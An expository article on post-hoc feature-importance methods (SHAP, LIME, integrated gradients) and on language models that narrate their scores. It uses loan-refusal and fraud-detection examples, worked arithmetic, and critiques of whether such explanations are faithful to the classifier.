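# Importance scores computed after a prediction, and what language-model accounts of them show about a classifier's reasoning

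## From prediction to scores to written explanation

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. Developers train it on past cases whose outcome they know. A feature is an item of information the classifier takes in about each case, such as an applicant's income or the length of the loan. Many accurate classifiers combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and a person who inspects one cannot see why it rated one applicant a good risk and another a bad one. Researchers have therefore built explainers, which are procedures that take a finished classifier and one of its predictions and give each feature an importance score, a number for how much the feature moved that prediction and in which direction. Well-known explainers include SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. More recently, researchers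 have added a language model, called the narrator, that turns the scores into ordinary prose, called a narration.

Three programs thus run in sequence to produce a narration, and a single refused loan can show what each contributes.

### The prediction

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used the German Credit data, a public set of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of multiple decision trees, on 800 of the applications. They withheld three of the 20 features (sex, age and foreign-worker status) from the forest as protected attributes. The forest was right on 76% of the 200 applications kept for testing.

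One applicant wanted to borrow 5,096 Deutsche Mark over 48 months, and the forest gave a 70% probability that this person was a bad credit risk. The researchers' threshold was 25%, and any applicant at or above it was refused, including this one. With a threshold of 75%, the same output would have led to approval. The refusals were an exercise, with no bank involved. The researchers chose their thresholds to get enough refusals to study, and 134 of the 200 test applicants were refused.

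### The importance scores

The explainer runs only after the prediction has been made. Van den Bulck and colleagues used TreeSHAP, a fast form of SHAP for tree-based models. For this applicant, the three features with the largest scores were the length of the loan, the balance of the checking account (between 0 and 200 DM) and the credit history. The first two pushed the prediction towards refusal, while the credit history pushed it towards approval.

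*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. SHAP starts from the classifier's average output, called the base value, which is the expected output when nothing is known about the applicant. It then adds the applicant's features one at a time and records how each one changes the expected output. The change can depend on which features were added earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The resulting scores plus the base value add up to the prediction.

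*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The importance scores are the linear model's weights, so they describe an approximation of the classifier near that one case.

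*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents integrated gradients, a method for neural networks. The method moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline input, such as an all-black image, to the real input, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way. The scores sum to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. The method would not work on the loan forest, because the forest's output changes in jumps and so has no informative gradient.

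All three explainers compute their scores post-hoc, from a finished model, so the scores play no part in the prediction they explain. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore bank OCBC looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. The classifier rates 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts have time to investigate about 100. The bank computes SHAP scores only for customers above the alert threshold of 0.8, or for a top group that staff select, so most customers get a prediction but no SHAP scores.

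### The prompt and the paragraph

The narrator usually has no access to the classifier. Everything it has about the case arrives in a prompt, so the prompt fixes what a narration can get right. The one that Van den Bulck and colleagues wrote is a good model of the type. It opens with the goal, which is to explain the decision to the person concerned, and continues in five parts:

1. A description of the data and of what the classifier predicts, with a statement that the classifier did not use the protected attributes.
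2. A short lesson on SHAP values. A larger absolute value means a stronger influence; a positive sign means a push towards the bad outcome, a negative sign a push towards the good one.
3. The applicant's profile, with the value of each feature and, where available, the average or distribution among approved applicants. The predicted probability and the threshold follow. Some versions also contain the protected attributes, because the study was about how these change the text.
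4. The three features with the largest absolute SHAP values, with those values.
5. The task. The text must cover the probability and what it means, which features mattered most, which way each of the three pushed, and what the applicant should do next. It must not contain numeric SHAP values, talk of algorithms or training, greetings or bullet points. It should address the applicant directly, work the feature names naturally into the prose and stay within 250 words.

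Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of five language models in the study, wrote a fluent letter from this prompt. The letter gives the 70% and the 25%, lists the 48-month term as the strongest factor against the applicant, and compares it with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants. It lists the low account balance next and then, "on a more positive note", the credit history, which "slightly offset" the other factors.

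Much of this comes directly from the prompt. The figures come from the profile, and the ranking and the directions come from the scores. The letter also says that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion", which raised concerns about repayment. TreeSHAP produced only a number for the balance, so the language model supplied that reason from what it has learned about lending. The letter then recommends a loan of closer to 18 months and perhaps a smaller sum. The sum was not among the top three features, so the language model had no importance score for it, and no step in the pipeline reruns the forest on a shorter or smaller loan to check whether the probability would fall below 25%.

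Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, call such additions assumptions, meaning general knowledge that nobody can check against the scores. They wanted these assumptions because a bare restatement of a table makes a poor story, so their prompt asks the narrator to suggest briefly why a feature could have contributed as it did. OCBC did the opposite. Zhang and colleagues forbid speculation beyond the data supplied and require the narrator to cite only features in the prompt and to attach feature names to every red flag.

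Prompts also differ in how much of the explainer's output they include. The OCBC prompt contains the top ten of 280 features, and the loan prompt contains three of the 17 that the forest uses. Neither gives the narrator scores for the lower-ranked features, and many small scores can add up. Prompts may also omit the base value, which is the starting point from which SHAP measures the scores. A heart-rhythm system in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* includes it, while the loan prompt gives averages among approved applicants instead. Those averages help a reader picture the case, but SHAP did not measure the scores from them.

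### Why people use narrations, and where

The main reason is that readers find score tables hard to understand. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that a refused applicant cannot be expected to know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means. Professionals do not always know either. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of healthcare staff who treat heart patients, a clinician told the interviewers, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." Most participants found the chart intuitive after a brief explanation, so instruction can remove part of the difficulty without a language model.

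Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, tested narrated explanations on 68 lay readers. When asked to pick the sentence that best summarised why an applicant got a given credit assessment, 83.8% chose correctly with a narration and 33.8% with a SHAP plot. This was the largest of the four gaps measured. The two formats were nearly level on which statement matched the explanation, and exactly level on what credit decision to make. There is also some evidence of a drawback. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found that well-written narrations raised confidence without raising accuracy, though the study used language models in place of human readers.

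European law provides another reason to explain the scores in words. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring, education and employment among its high-risk uses, and Article 86 gives people affected by decisions in those areas a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A table of numerical scores probably would not meet that standard.

Research has covered the same fields. Van den Bulck and colleagues generated narrations for borrowers, staff denied a promotion, pupils sent to remedial classes and applicants rejected by law school. The decisions were hypothetical and based on public data. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024) turns importance scores into feedback for students, and its developers tested it with 114 university students. In medicine, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, predicted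 which psychiatric patients would return to the emergency department within 30 days. They had a language model write up the SHAP scores for clinicians, arguing that the numbers alone lack the context a clinician needs to act.

OCBC's system is in live use. Analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the older rules. That improvement reflects which customers the classifier flags, so it does not measure the quality of the narrations. Zhang and colleagues report that analysts commented favourably on them.

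### Two questions inside the word "faithful"

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the source of the standard vocabulary for judging explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. In one of the paper's examples, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

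"Faithful" can mean two things when applied to a narration. A narration is faithful to the scores if it reports the importance scores and the case data correctly. It is faithful to the classifier if it correctly describes what the classifier did or depends on. This second kind of faithfulness requires that the scores themselves describe the classifier. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measure faithfulness to the scores by comparing the text with the table in the prompt. They say that the result carries over to the classifier on the assumption that the table is itself fully faithful.

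Readers can easily miss the assumption. Van den Bulck and colleagues describe the loan letter as "fully faithful", meaning that its feature values, directions, ranking and probability match the prompt. That is a real achievement for a narrator, but an applicant who saw the phrase on a refusal would surely take it as a statement about the forest.

Each kind of faithfulness can fail even when the other steps work. In an early example from Martens and colleagues, a loan applicant's data list the housing as rented, but GPT-4's narration says the applicant lives in "their own house". The narration misreports the case, even though the scores may have been excellent. Lay readers in the same research judged narrations convincing 93.2% of the time, but this measures plausibility and would not have revealed the error.

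A written explanation can report importance scores accurately and still mislead a clinician if the scores themselves are misleading, which is harder to spot than a misreported score. Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, predicted which patients would have poor pain control after abdominal surgery. They computed "SHAP-inspired" importance scores by shuffling one feature at random and recording how far the predicted probability moved, without SHAP's averaging over feature orders. Several of their features derive from the same two pain readings, including the mean of the two and the difference between them. Shuffling one of these leaves much of the same information in the others, so a feature can score low even when the classifier relies heavily on the information it carries.

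Wang and colleagues define their narrator as a function of the predicted probability, the importance scores and the patient's data. A stronger language model can eliminate mistakes like the rented house, but it cannot check the scores against the classifier they are supposed to describe, because the classifier is not one of its inputs.

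## Separate what the decision used from what was computed afterwards

The loan letter lists the 48-month term as the strongest factor against the applicant. That ranking came from TreeSHAP, which ran after the forest refused the loan. The forest itself did not rank the features, though most readers would take the letter to mean that it gave the term the most weight. To judge the letter as an account of the refusal, readers need to know how TreeSHAP's scores relate to the refusal.

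### What each program takes in

Write f for the classifier and x for the applicant's data. Then:

output = f(x)

An explainer, E, needs both of these and also a reference, r, which is the input or group of cases it measures from:

scores = E(f, x, r)

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same notation for every method that explains a single prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues include the baseline in their definition of an attribution.

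The scores do not appear in the first equation, so they do not affect the output. The two often change together because both depend on the classifier and the applicant's data. Using a different reference changes the scores but not the output, as does a programming error in the explainer. If a bank deletes the explainer, the classifier's decisions stay the same, and OCBC already does without SHAP scores for most of its customers.

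SHAP and LIME run the classifier, often many times, on altered versions of the applicant's data. The run that produced the refusal used none of those results. If income was one of the inputs, that run used the applicant's income but not its importance score, which SHAP or LIME computed afterwards.

A decision used importance scores if different scores would have changed it. When the scores were computed doesn't settle this, even though "post-hoc" is Latin for "after this". Suppose a bank computes scores for all its applicants overnight and runs the classifier when its branches open. The scores exist before the decisions, but the decisions would be the same without them. If a loan officer instead reads the scores after the classifier has run and before signing a refusal, they may well affect what the officer does.

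### A refusal worked by hand

Suppose a lender rates applicants with the formula 0.5a + 0.3b − 0.4c, where a is income, b is years in the current job and c is existing debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The lender refuses anyone whose result is below 0. One applicant scores 0.2 for income, 0.5 for years in the job and 0.9 for debt. The formula gives 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.36 = −0.11, so the lender refuses the applicant.

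For a linear model like this one, SHAP and integrated gradients both multiply each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. Suppose average applicants have the values 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which give an output of 0.29, and approved applicants have 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, which give 0.46.

| | Income | Years in job | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms the model added | +0.10 | +0.15 | −0.36 | −0.11 |
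| Scores against average applicants | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Scores against approved applicants | −0.30 | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.57 |

Both sets of scores are correct, and both add up to the same result (0.29 − 0.40 = −0.11 and 0.46 − 0.57 = −0.11). But a narrator would write a different letter from each set. Income and debt are equally important when the applicant is compared with average applicants, but income is the most important factor when the comparison is with approved applicants. "Your low income counted against you" is true as a comparison with either group, but it misdescribes the model's own sum, in which income raised the result by 0.10 and debt was the only negative term.

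The model made one calculation, and the income term in it was neither −0.20 nor −0.30. Some references may suit a question better than others, but the choice of reference cannot change the refusal.

With a reference of all zeros, the scores would be +0.10, +0.15 and −0.36, exactly the terms the model added. But the explainer would still have calculated them separately, and the refusal would not depend on that calculation.

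### A measurement made afterwards can be accurate

The table's scores against average applicants describe exactly how the model depends on each feature, even though they were computed after the prediction and the model never used them. Giving the applicant an average income of 0.6 raises the output by 0.20, from −0.11 to 0.09, which is enough for approval. Giving them average debt instead also raises the output by 0.20. Their time in the job is already average, so its score is 0.

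Because the scores were computed after the prediction, they could not have been the basis of the decision, but they may still be faithful to the classifier. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, treat an explanation as something a method computes from a model, as in the equation above. On this view, an explanation is faithful if it is right about the model, regardless of when it was produced.

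Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, go further and propose a design in which the explanation deliberately comes second. They call it predict-select-verify, and it works on text:

1. A classifier reads a whole text, such as a product review, and makes its prediction.
2. A selector picks out some of the words.
3. The system runs the classifier on those words alone and accepts them only if the prediction is the same.

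The classifier had already made its prediction from the full text, so the selection cannot have caused it. Readers can rightly take the highlighted words as evidence for the prediction, since the system has checked that they support it, but would be wrong to take them as everything the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a faithful explanation also has to match what people will assume about how it was produced. The loan letter has this problem because, although its ranking may be a good measurement, "the strongest factor" sounds like a description of how the forest reached its decision.

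### Two programs, one set of scores

An accurate measurement of dependence can still leave the procedure unknown. Call the lender's program P. A second program, Q, stores the profile of the average applicant and computes

0.29 + 0.5(a − 0.6) + 0.3(b − 0.5) − 0.4(c − 0.4)

Multiplying out the brackets cancels the constants and leaves 0.5a + 0.3b − 0.4c, so P and Q give the same output for every possible applicant. But they compute it differently: for the refused applicant, P adds +0.10, +0.15 and −0.36, while Q starts at 0.29 and adds −0.20, 0 and −0.20.

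An explainer that only queries outputs submits altered applicants and records the results. P and Q return the same answer to every query, so the explainer computes the same scores for both, provided it uses the same reference and random draws. With average applicants as the reference, the scores happen to match the terms that Q added, not those that P added. You cannot tell from the scores which program the lender runs, and more queries would not help.

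Some designers want scores to depend only on how a network's outputs vary with its inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues require this property, which they call implementation invariance, so that two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs must receive identical attributions. Training can produce different internal weights for the same function, and they do not want those differences to affect the scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) puts the requirement more bluntly, saying that attributions must ignore all aspects of the implementation. Integrated gradients satisfies it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass the output backwards through a network's layers, do not, so they can give different scores to two networks that behave identically. Sundararajan and colleagues count that as a defect. Even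 so, this sensitivity to the implementation would not make either method a description of the network's procedure, since scores can vary with the implementation without showing how it works.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) applies this distinction to people and machines. P and Q are only weakly equivalent.

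The same thing happens in real networks. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built a network with feedback loops and another in which signals travel only forwards. Both give the same output for the same input at a fixed delay. They proved that no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell the two apart, whereas recording a single internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. They also compared training runs of a language model that differed only in the random seed. Two of the runs behaved similarly, though not identically, solving the same task with 99% and 97% accuracy, but one carried the answer in a single attention head, a small component of the network, and the other in five.

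How much this matters depends on what "reasoning" means. Jacovi and Goldberg, in their paper on defining faithfulness, found that many tests rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under that assumption, an explainer that treated P and Q differently would be unfaithful. P and Q refute the assumption if the steps of a calculation count as reasoning, because they make the same predictions by different steps. If reasoning means only the function from inputs to outputs, the scores leave out none of it.

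The difference between P and Q hardly matters to the applicant, but it can matter to an engineer. Suppose someone updates Q's stored average income from 0.6 to 0.7 and forgets to update the 0.29. Every applicant's output falls by 0.05. P contains no stored average that could cause this fault, so the engineer needs to know which program is running. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) separates "introspective" explanations, which draw on the system's actual decision process, from "post-hoc rationalisation", which it describes as having limited relevance to the underlying decision or fault. This is right about faults like this one but too strong about decisions, because an applicant who learns that they would have been approved with average debt has learned something relevant to the decision.

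### Implied by the model, and true of people too

The scores follow by arithmetic from f, x and r, but that doesn't make them part of the basis for the decision. The lender's formula also implies the output for every other possible applicant, and a separate set of scores for every possible reference. The refusal used none of these. If being implied were enough, all those sets of scores would be the basis of the same refusal. Scores can still be accurate, because they are facts about the model that a good explainer can work out.

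A similar gap exists when a language model explains its own answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the model may well contain the information that explains the answer, but it generates the explanation in a further run, with the answer already in its input. That run need not use the part of the network that drove the answer. Suppose researchers know that a certain change to the input alters the answer, but the explanation never mentions it. The second run may have ignored that information or used it without mentioning it. The text would be the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the computation to tell which happened.

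Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, offers a different defence based on human behaviour. People also explain their decisions afterwards, and the processes of deciding and explaining may be distinct. People still find one another's explanations useful, even though brains are opaque. In Lipton's example, a student asks an adviser where to submit a paper. The name of a conference alone is of limited use, but further explanation helps the student combine the adviser's knowledge with their own.

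This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an explanation is worthless unless it exposes the mechanism, but it gives little reason to believe that a given explanation is true, and Lipton does not claim that it does. Lipton also warns in the same paper that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially when they are optimised to please. For example, admissions officers may attribute decisions to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" when the real cause is racial or gender discrimination. Lipton asks researchers who propose a post-hoc method to state its objective and show evidence that the method achieves it.

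The comparison also flatters the narrator. A person who explains a decision at least took part in it, and the narrator did not.

### The dispute over post-hoc explanation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument against explanations computed after a prediction. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin has in mind explanations that are themselves models imitating the original. The argument is strong against these, including LIME, whose straight-line approximation of a forest is bound to be wrong somewhere. But it does not apply to every importance score. The −0.20 for income is the exact answer to one question about the lender's model, not an imitation of the model, much as an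 average salary can be correct without listing anyone's pay.

Rudin has a stronger example from criminal justice. Models that predict reoffending mostly use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the American data. An imitation that uses race could therefore reproduce many of a model's predictions and lead people to conclude that the model uses race, even if it never received race as an input. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it built a linear imitation of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts, and accused the tool of depending on race. Sundararajan and colleagues also require an explainer to give a score of zero to any variable the function does not depend on, and explainers that meet this requirement avoid the error.

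Rudin, a critic of such outputs, suggests calling them "summary statistics" of predictions. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, who want to reform the field, similarly regard explanations as statistics of complicated functions in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024). They complain that research papers rarely discuss how these statistics relate to the questions people actually have. The causal order supports this shared description, because the scores describe a prediction that has already been made and play no part in producing it.

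Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can read. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Readable models are often practical for tables of loan data. The lender in the worked example needs no explainer, because it can print the three terms. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" also need testing. Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers by which some networks weigh parts of their input, as built-in explanations, but later work cast doubt on that use.

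Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, criticise both inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. They argue that models built to be interpretable often constrain only one part of a network and leave the rest opaque. They also argue that researchers keep proposing post-hoc importance measures and then debunking them, and that without guarantees nobody could recognise a faithful method if one appeared. They would still use post-hoc explanations where someone can check the result independently. In drug discovery, for example, an explanation can suggest a hypothesis that a laboratory then tests. Madsen has since helped to build a language model with interpretability as a training goal. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call post-hoc tools useful but object that the models being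 explained were not trained to support such explanations.

The critics' best point is probably that nothing guarantees the scores describe the classifier correctly. This follows from the causal order, since the scores are computed after the prediction and can't affect it. If a classifier uses income wrongly, its predictions get worse and somebody may notice. An error in the scores leaves the predictions unchanged, so a bank could send out wrong scores for years without any sign of it in its default rate.

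Readers may learn little even from correct scores. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the classifier might behave on other cases, beyond what the prediction already showed. Suppose the refused applicant knows the profile of approved applicants and that the lender's model is linear. The applicant can then find each weight by dividing the score by the difference between their own value and the one in the profile: −0.30 ÷ −0.6 = 0.5 for income, −0.03 ÷ −0.1 = 0.3 for time in the job, and −0.24 ÷ 0.6 = −0.4 for debt. With these weights and the output, the applicant can work out the whole function. If the comparison were with average applicants instead, the weight for time in the job would stay unknown, because the score and the difference would both be 0, and 0 ÷ 0 is undefined.

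This worked because the applicant already knew that the model was linear. Günther and colleagues prove that even exact SHAP scores are not informative, in their sense, if the model may be a decision tree of any size, but that they become informative if the tree's depth is limited. So a reader needs to know how simple the classifier is before drawing conclusions about other cases, and a narration rarely includes that information.

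Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, makes the strongest claim, that post-hoc explanations have "no formal relationship" to the reasoning that produced the output. This is false of the model's function, since the scores in the table come from the model by an exact rule and add up to the difference between two of its outputs. It is mostly right about the steps of the computation, as P and Q show. Leonelli infers that nobody can properly contest a decision with SHAP or LIME, since a challenge to the explanation is not a challenge to the model. But the scores can help an applicant contest an incorrect input. If the lender recorded the applicant's debt as 0.9 and the true figure is 0.4, the score for debt identifies the right entry, and correcting it brings approval. The scores are less useful to an applicant who thinks the lender penalises debt too heavily, because that applicant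 needs the model's weight on debt, which is −0.4, and the scores are −0.20 and −0.24.

Other critics are concerned with whether an explanation holds outside the classifier. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) studied counterfactual explanations, which give a small change to the input that would alter the predicted class. They trained a forest of three trees on artificial data with two classes, red and blue. The forest was 98% accurate, but it classified as red a region that contained no red training cases. A counterfactual from that region would be useless as advice, but it would describe the forest correctly, so the fault lies with the classifier rather than the explanation.

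Oh and Jin generalise the worry, arguing that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not establish how the world works, because a model can predict outcomes without using the mechanism that produces them. Scores can support the claim that the output depends on the account balance, but not the loan letter's remark that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion", which is a claim about borrowers and needs evidence about them.

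### When scores do enter a decision

Importance scores can affect decisions if a developer uses them during training, for example by adding a penalty whenever a chosen feature scores too high. Suppose such a penalty shrinks the lender's weight on debt from −0.4 to −0.2 and leaves the other weights unchanged. The refused applicant's total is now 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.18 = 0.07, so the lender approves the loan. The training scores helped cause this approval because they changed f, and without them the lender would still have refused the applicant. Any scores that an explainer computes for this applicant afterwards played no part in the approval, so deleting the explainer after training would not have changed the decision.

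Madsen and colleagues describe a related approach in which developers train the classifier so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. But when developers trained an explainer and a predictor together, the explainer often learned to encode the prediction in the explanation.

Scores can also affect a model's later predictions if people use them to change the model. Madsen and colleagues imagine an explanation showing that the word "Woman", in "Member of Woman's Chess Club", influenced a hiring recommendation. If a developer retrains the model in response, the scores affect every later recommendation but not the one they were computed for.

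When a person acts on a classifier's output, the person's decision is separate from the classifier's. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that a network reading medical images could show a doctor which part of the image led to its result, so that the doctor can allow for the network's weaknesses. The network's output is still f(x), but the doctor's decision may depend on the output, the scores and whatever else the doctor knows. Similarly, OCBC's analysts read narrations of the alerts they investigate. A narration may influence the analyst's verdict, but it can't have influenced the alert because it was written afterwards.

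Errors in the scores are more serious here because they can change what happens to someone, as can the choice of reference. An officer who sees −0.30 for income and −0.24 for debt may ask about the applicant's job prospects, while one who sees −0.20 for each may ask about the debt as well. Neither set of scores shows what the officer then relied on, so somebody has to ask the officer or read the file to find out.

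Suppose the lender replaces the officer with a second program that sends a refusal to a human reviewer whenever one feature accounts for more than half of the total score, ignoring signs. If the reference is average applicants, income and debt each account for exactly half, so the refusal stands. If the reference is approved applicants, income accounts for 0.30 out of 0.57, or 53%, so the case goes to a reviewer. The classifier's output is −0.11 in both cases. An honest explanation of the referral has to mention the scores and the reference, because the rule used both.

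## Work out what the scores measure

SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients can give different numbers for the same refusal and all be correct, because they measure different things. Anyone who writes or judges a narration should know what the formulas leave out, since a narrator tends to add claims about it that sound like part of the result.

### Shapley scores

SHAP takes its arithmetic from cooperative game theory. In 1951 Lloyd Shapley introduced a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. SHAP treats the features as players and the classifier's output as the winnings. The score of feature i is

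φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- n is the number of features.
- S is a group of features that does not include i. The sum (Σ) runs over every such group, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of features in the group.
- v(S) is the classifier's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and values from the reference fill in the rest.
- The second bracket is the change in that output when feature i joins the group.
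- The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The sign ! means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

A feature's score is how far it moves the output when the applicant's values replace the reference values one feature at a time, averaged over every possible order. The loan forest has 17 features, which form 131,072 possible groups of features. Lukassen and colleagues note that TreeSHAP can still compute the scores exactly for tree models in reasonable time.

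Lundberg and Lee proved that only these scores have three properties at once: they add up to the prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. People often treat this uniqueness as a reason to trust SHAP, but Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) question that reason in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The classical proof depends on a rule called additivity, under which the scores for the sum of two games equal the sum of the scores for each. Game theorists have called that rule "mathematically convenient", and without it other divisions are possible. The proof shows that there is only one way to divide an output under certain rules, but not that dividing it is a sensible way to explain a decision.

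### LIME

LIME looks for the simple model g that makes the following total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

- f is the classifier and x is the case.
- z is an altered copy of the case, and z′ is the same copy written as a list of 1s and 0s, with 1 for each feature kept and 0 for each one removed.
- g multiplies each entry of z′ by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are the importance scores.
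- D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly distant copies stop counting.
- Ω is a penalty on complicated explanations. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use it to forbid more than a chosen number of words.

Here the scores are the weights that best reproduce the classifier's outputs on altered copies near this case. They depend partly on σ and the limit on features, both of which the user chooses.

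Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a linear model may fit badly if the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the case. The available features may also be unable to express what the classifier does. For example, the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the linear model fits and showing users the estimate. A narrator should receive that estimate along with the weights.

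LIME and SHAP are more similar than their formulas make them look. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's kind of regression produces Shapley scores if the copies have the right weights, with infinite weight on the copy that keeps every feature and the one that keeps none. LIME usually uses different weights, and its scores need not add up to the prediction.

### Integrated gradients

For a neural network f, a case x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

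(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. The fraction after the integral sign is the slope of the output with respect to feature i at each point along the way. The integral averages those slopes, and the first bracket multiplies the average by the change in feature i from baseline to case. The score therefore measures how much of the change in output comes through feature i when all the features move from baseline to case together and in proportion.

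A feature that the network ignores scores zero because its slope is zero everywhere. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property among the method's axioms. But a feature whose value equals its baseline also scores zero, however much the network relies on it, because the first bracket in the formula is then zero. For example, if a network recognises black cats by their fur and the baseline is all black, every black pixel of that fur would score zero.

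### Equal scores, three different answers

Suppose a bank's fraud classifier looks for two warning signs on a payment, a new device and a foreign address. A customer's payment has both. The reference is a payment with neither, and the classifier could be any of three functions:

| | AND | Average | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither sign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one sign | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
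| Output with both signs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley score of each sign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under AND, the first sign to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each sign comes second in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5. Under OR, the first sign adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each again scores 0.5. Under the average, each sign adds 0.5 in either order, so each scores 0.5 here too.

The customer wants to know whether the bank would have held the payment if it had come from the usual phone. Under AND, removing the new device changes the output to 0, so the bank would have released the payment. Under OR, the output stays at 1, so the bank would still have held it. Under the average, the output is 0.5, so the answer depends on the bank's threshold. "The new device and the foreign address contributed equally" is true in all three cases, but "either one would have been enough" is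 true only under OR. A narrator can't determine from two scores of 0.5 whether the classifier uses OR.

This is because the effect of changing one feature while leaving the others as they were is only one term in the formula's average, the term in which S contains all the other features. That term has a weight of 1/n, which is less than 6% for a forest with 17 features. The rest of the weight goes to terms that use hypothetical applicants who have only some of the real applicant's values.

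Integrated gradients also gives AND and OR the same scores when both features are 1. A smooth version of AND is the product of the two features, and a smooth version of OR is their sum minus their product. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for each feature rises from 0 to 1 for AND and falls from 1 to 0 for OR. The average slope is 0.5 in both cases, so each feature gets a score of 0.5.

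LIME can separate the three functions, depending on its settings. If a copy with one sign removed counts half as much as the original and a copy with both removed counts a quarter as much, fitting a line with a constant term gives each sign a weight of 0.67 under AND, 0.5 under the average and 0.33 under OR. The weights lean towards the effect of removing one sign because those copies are nearest the original. If all copies count equally, all three functions give 0.5 again. The difference therefore depends on σ, which narrations hardly ever mention.

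Shapley scores split every joint effect equally among the features that produce it. Kumar and colleagues show that this can look odd when a classifier multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and average 0, each gets the same score whatever its size, so values of 10 and 0.1, whose product is 1, score 0.5 each. They also use an example from the philosophy of explanation, in which a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both, people prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. When the reference case has the wrong temperature and neither mutation, Shapley scores give two-thirds to the temperature and one-sixth to each mutation. A narration could truthfully include the statement that each mutation contributed, even though removing either one alone would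 not have changed the wings.

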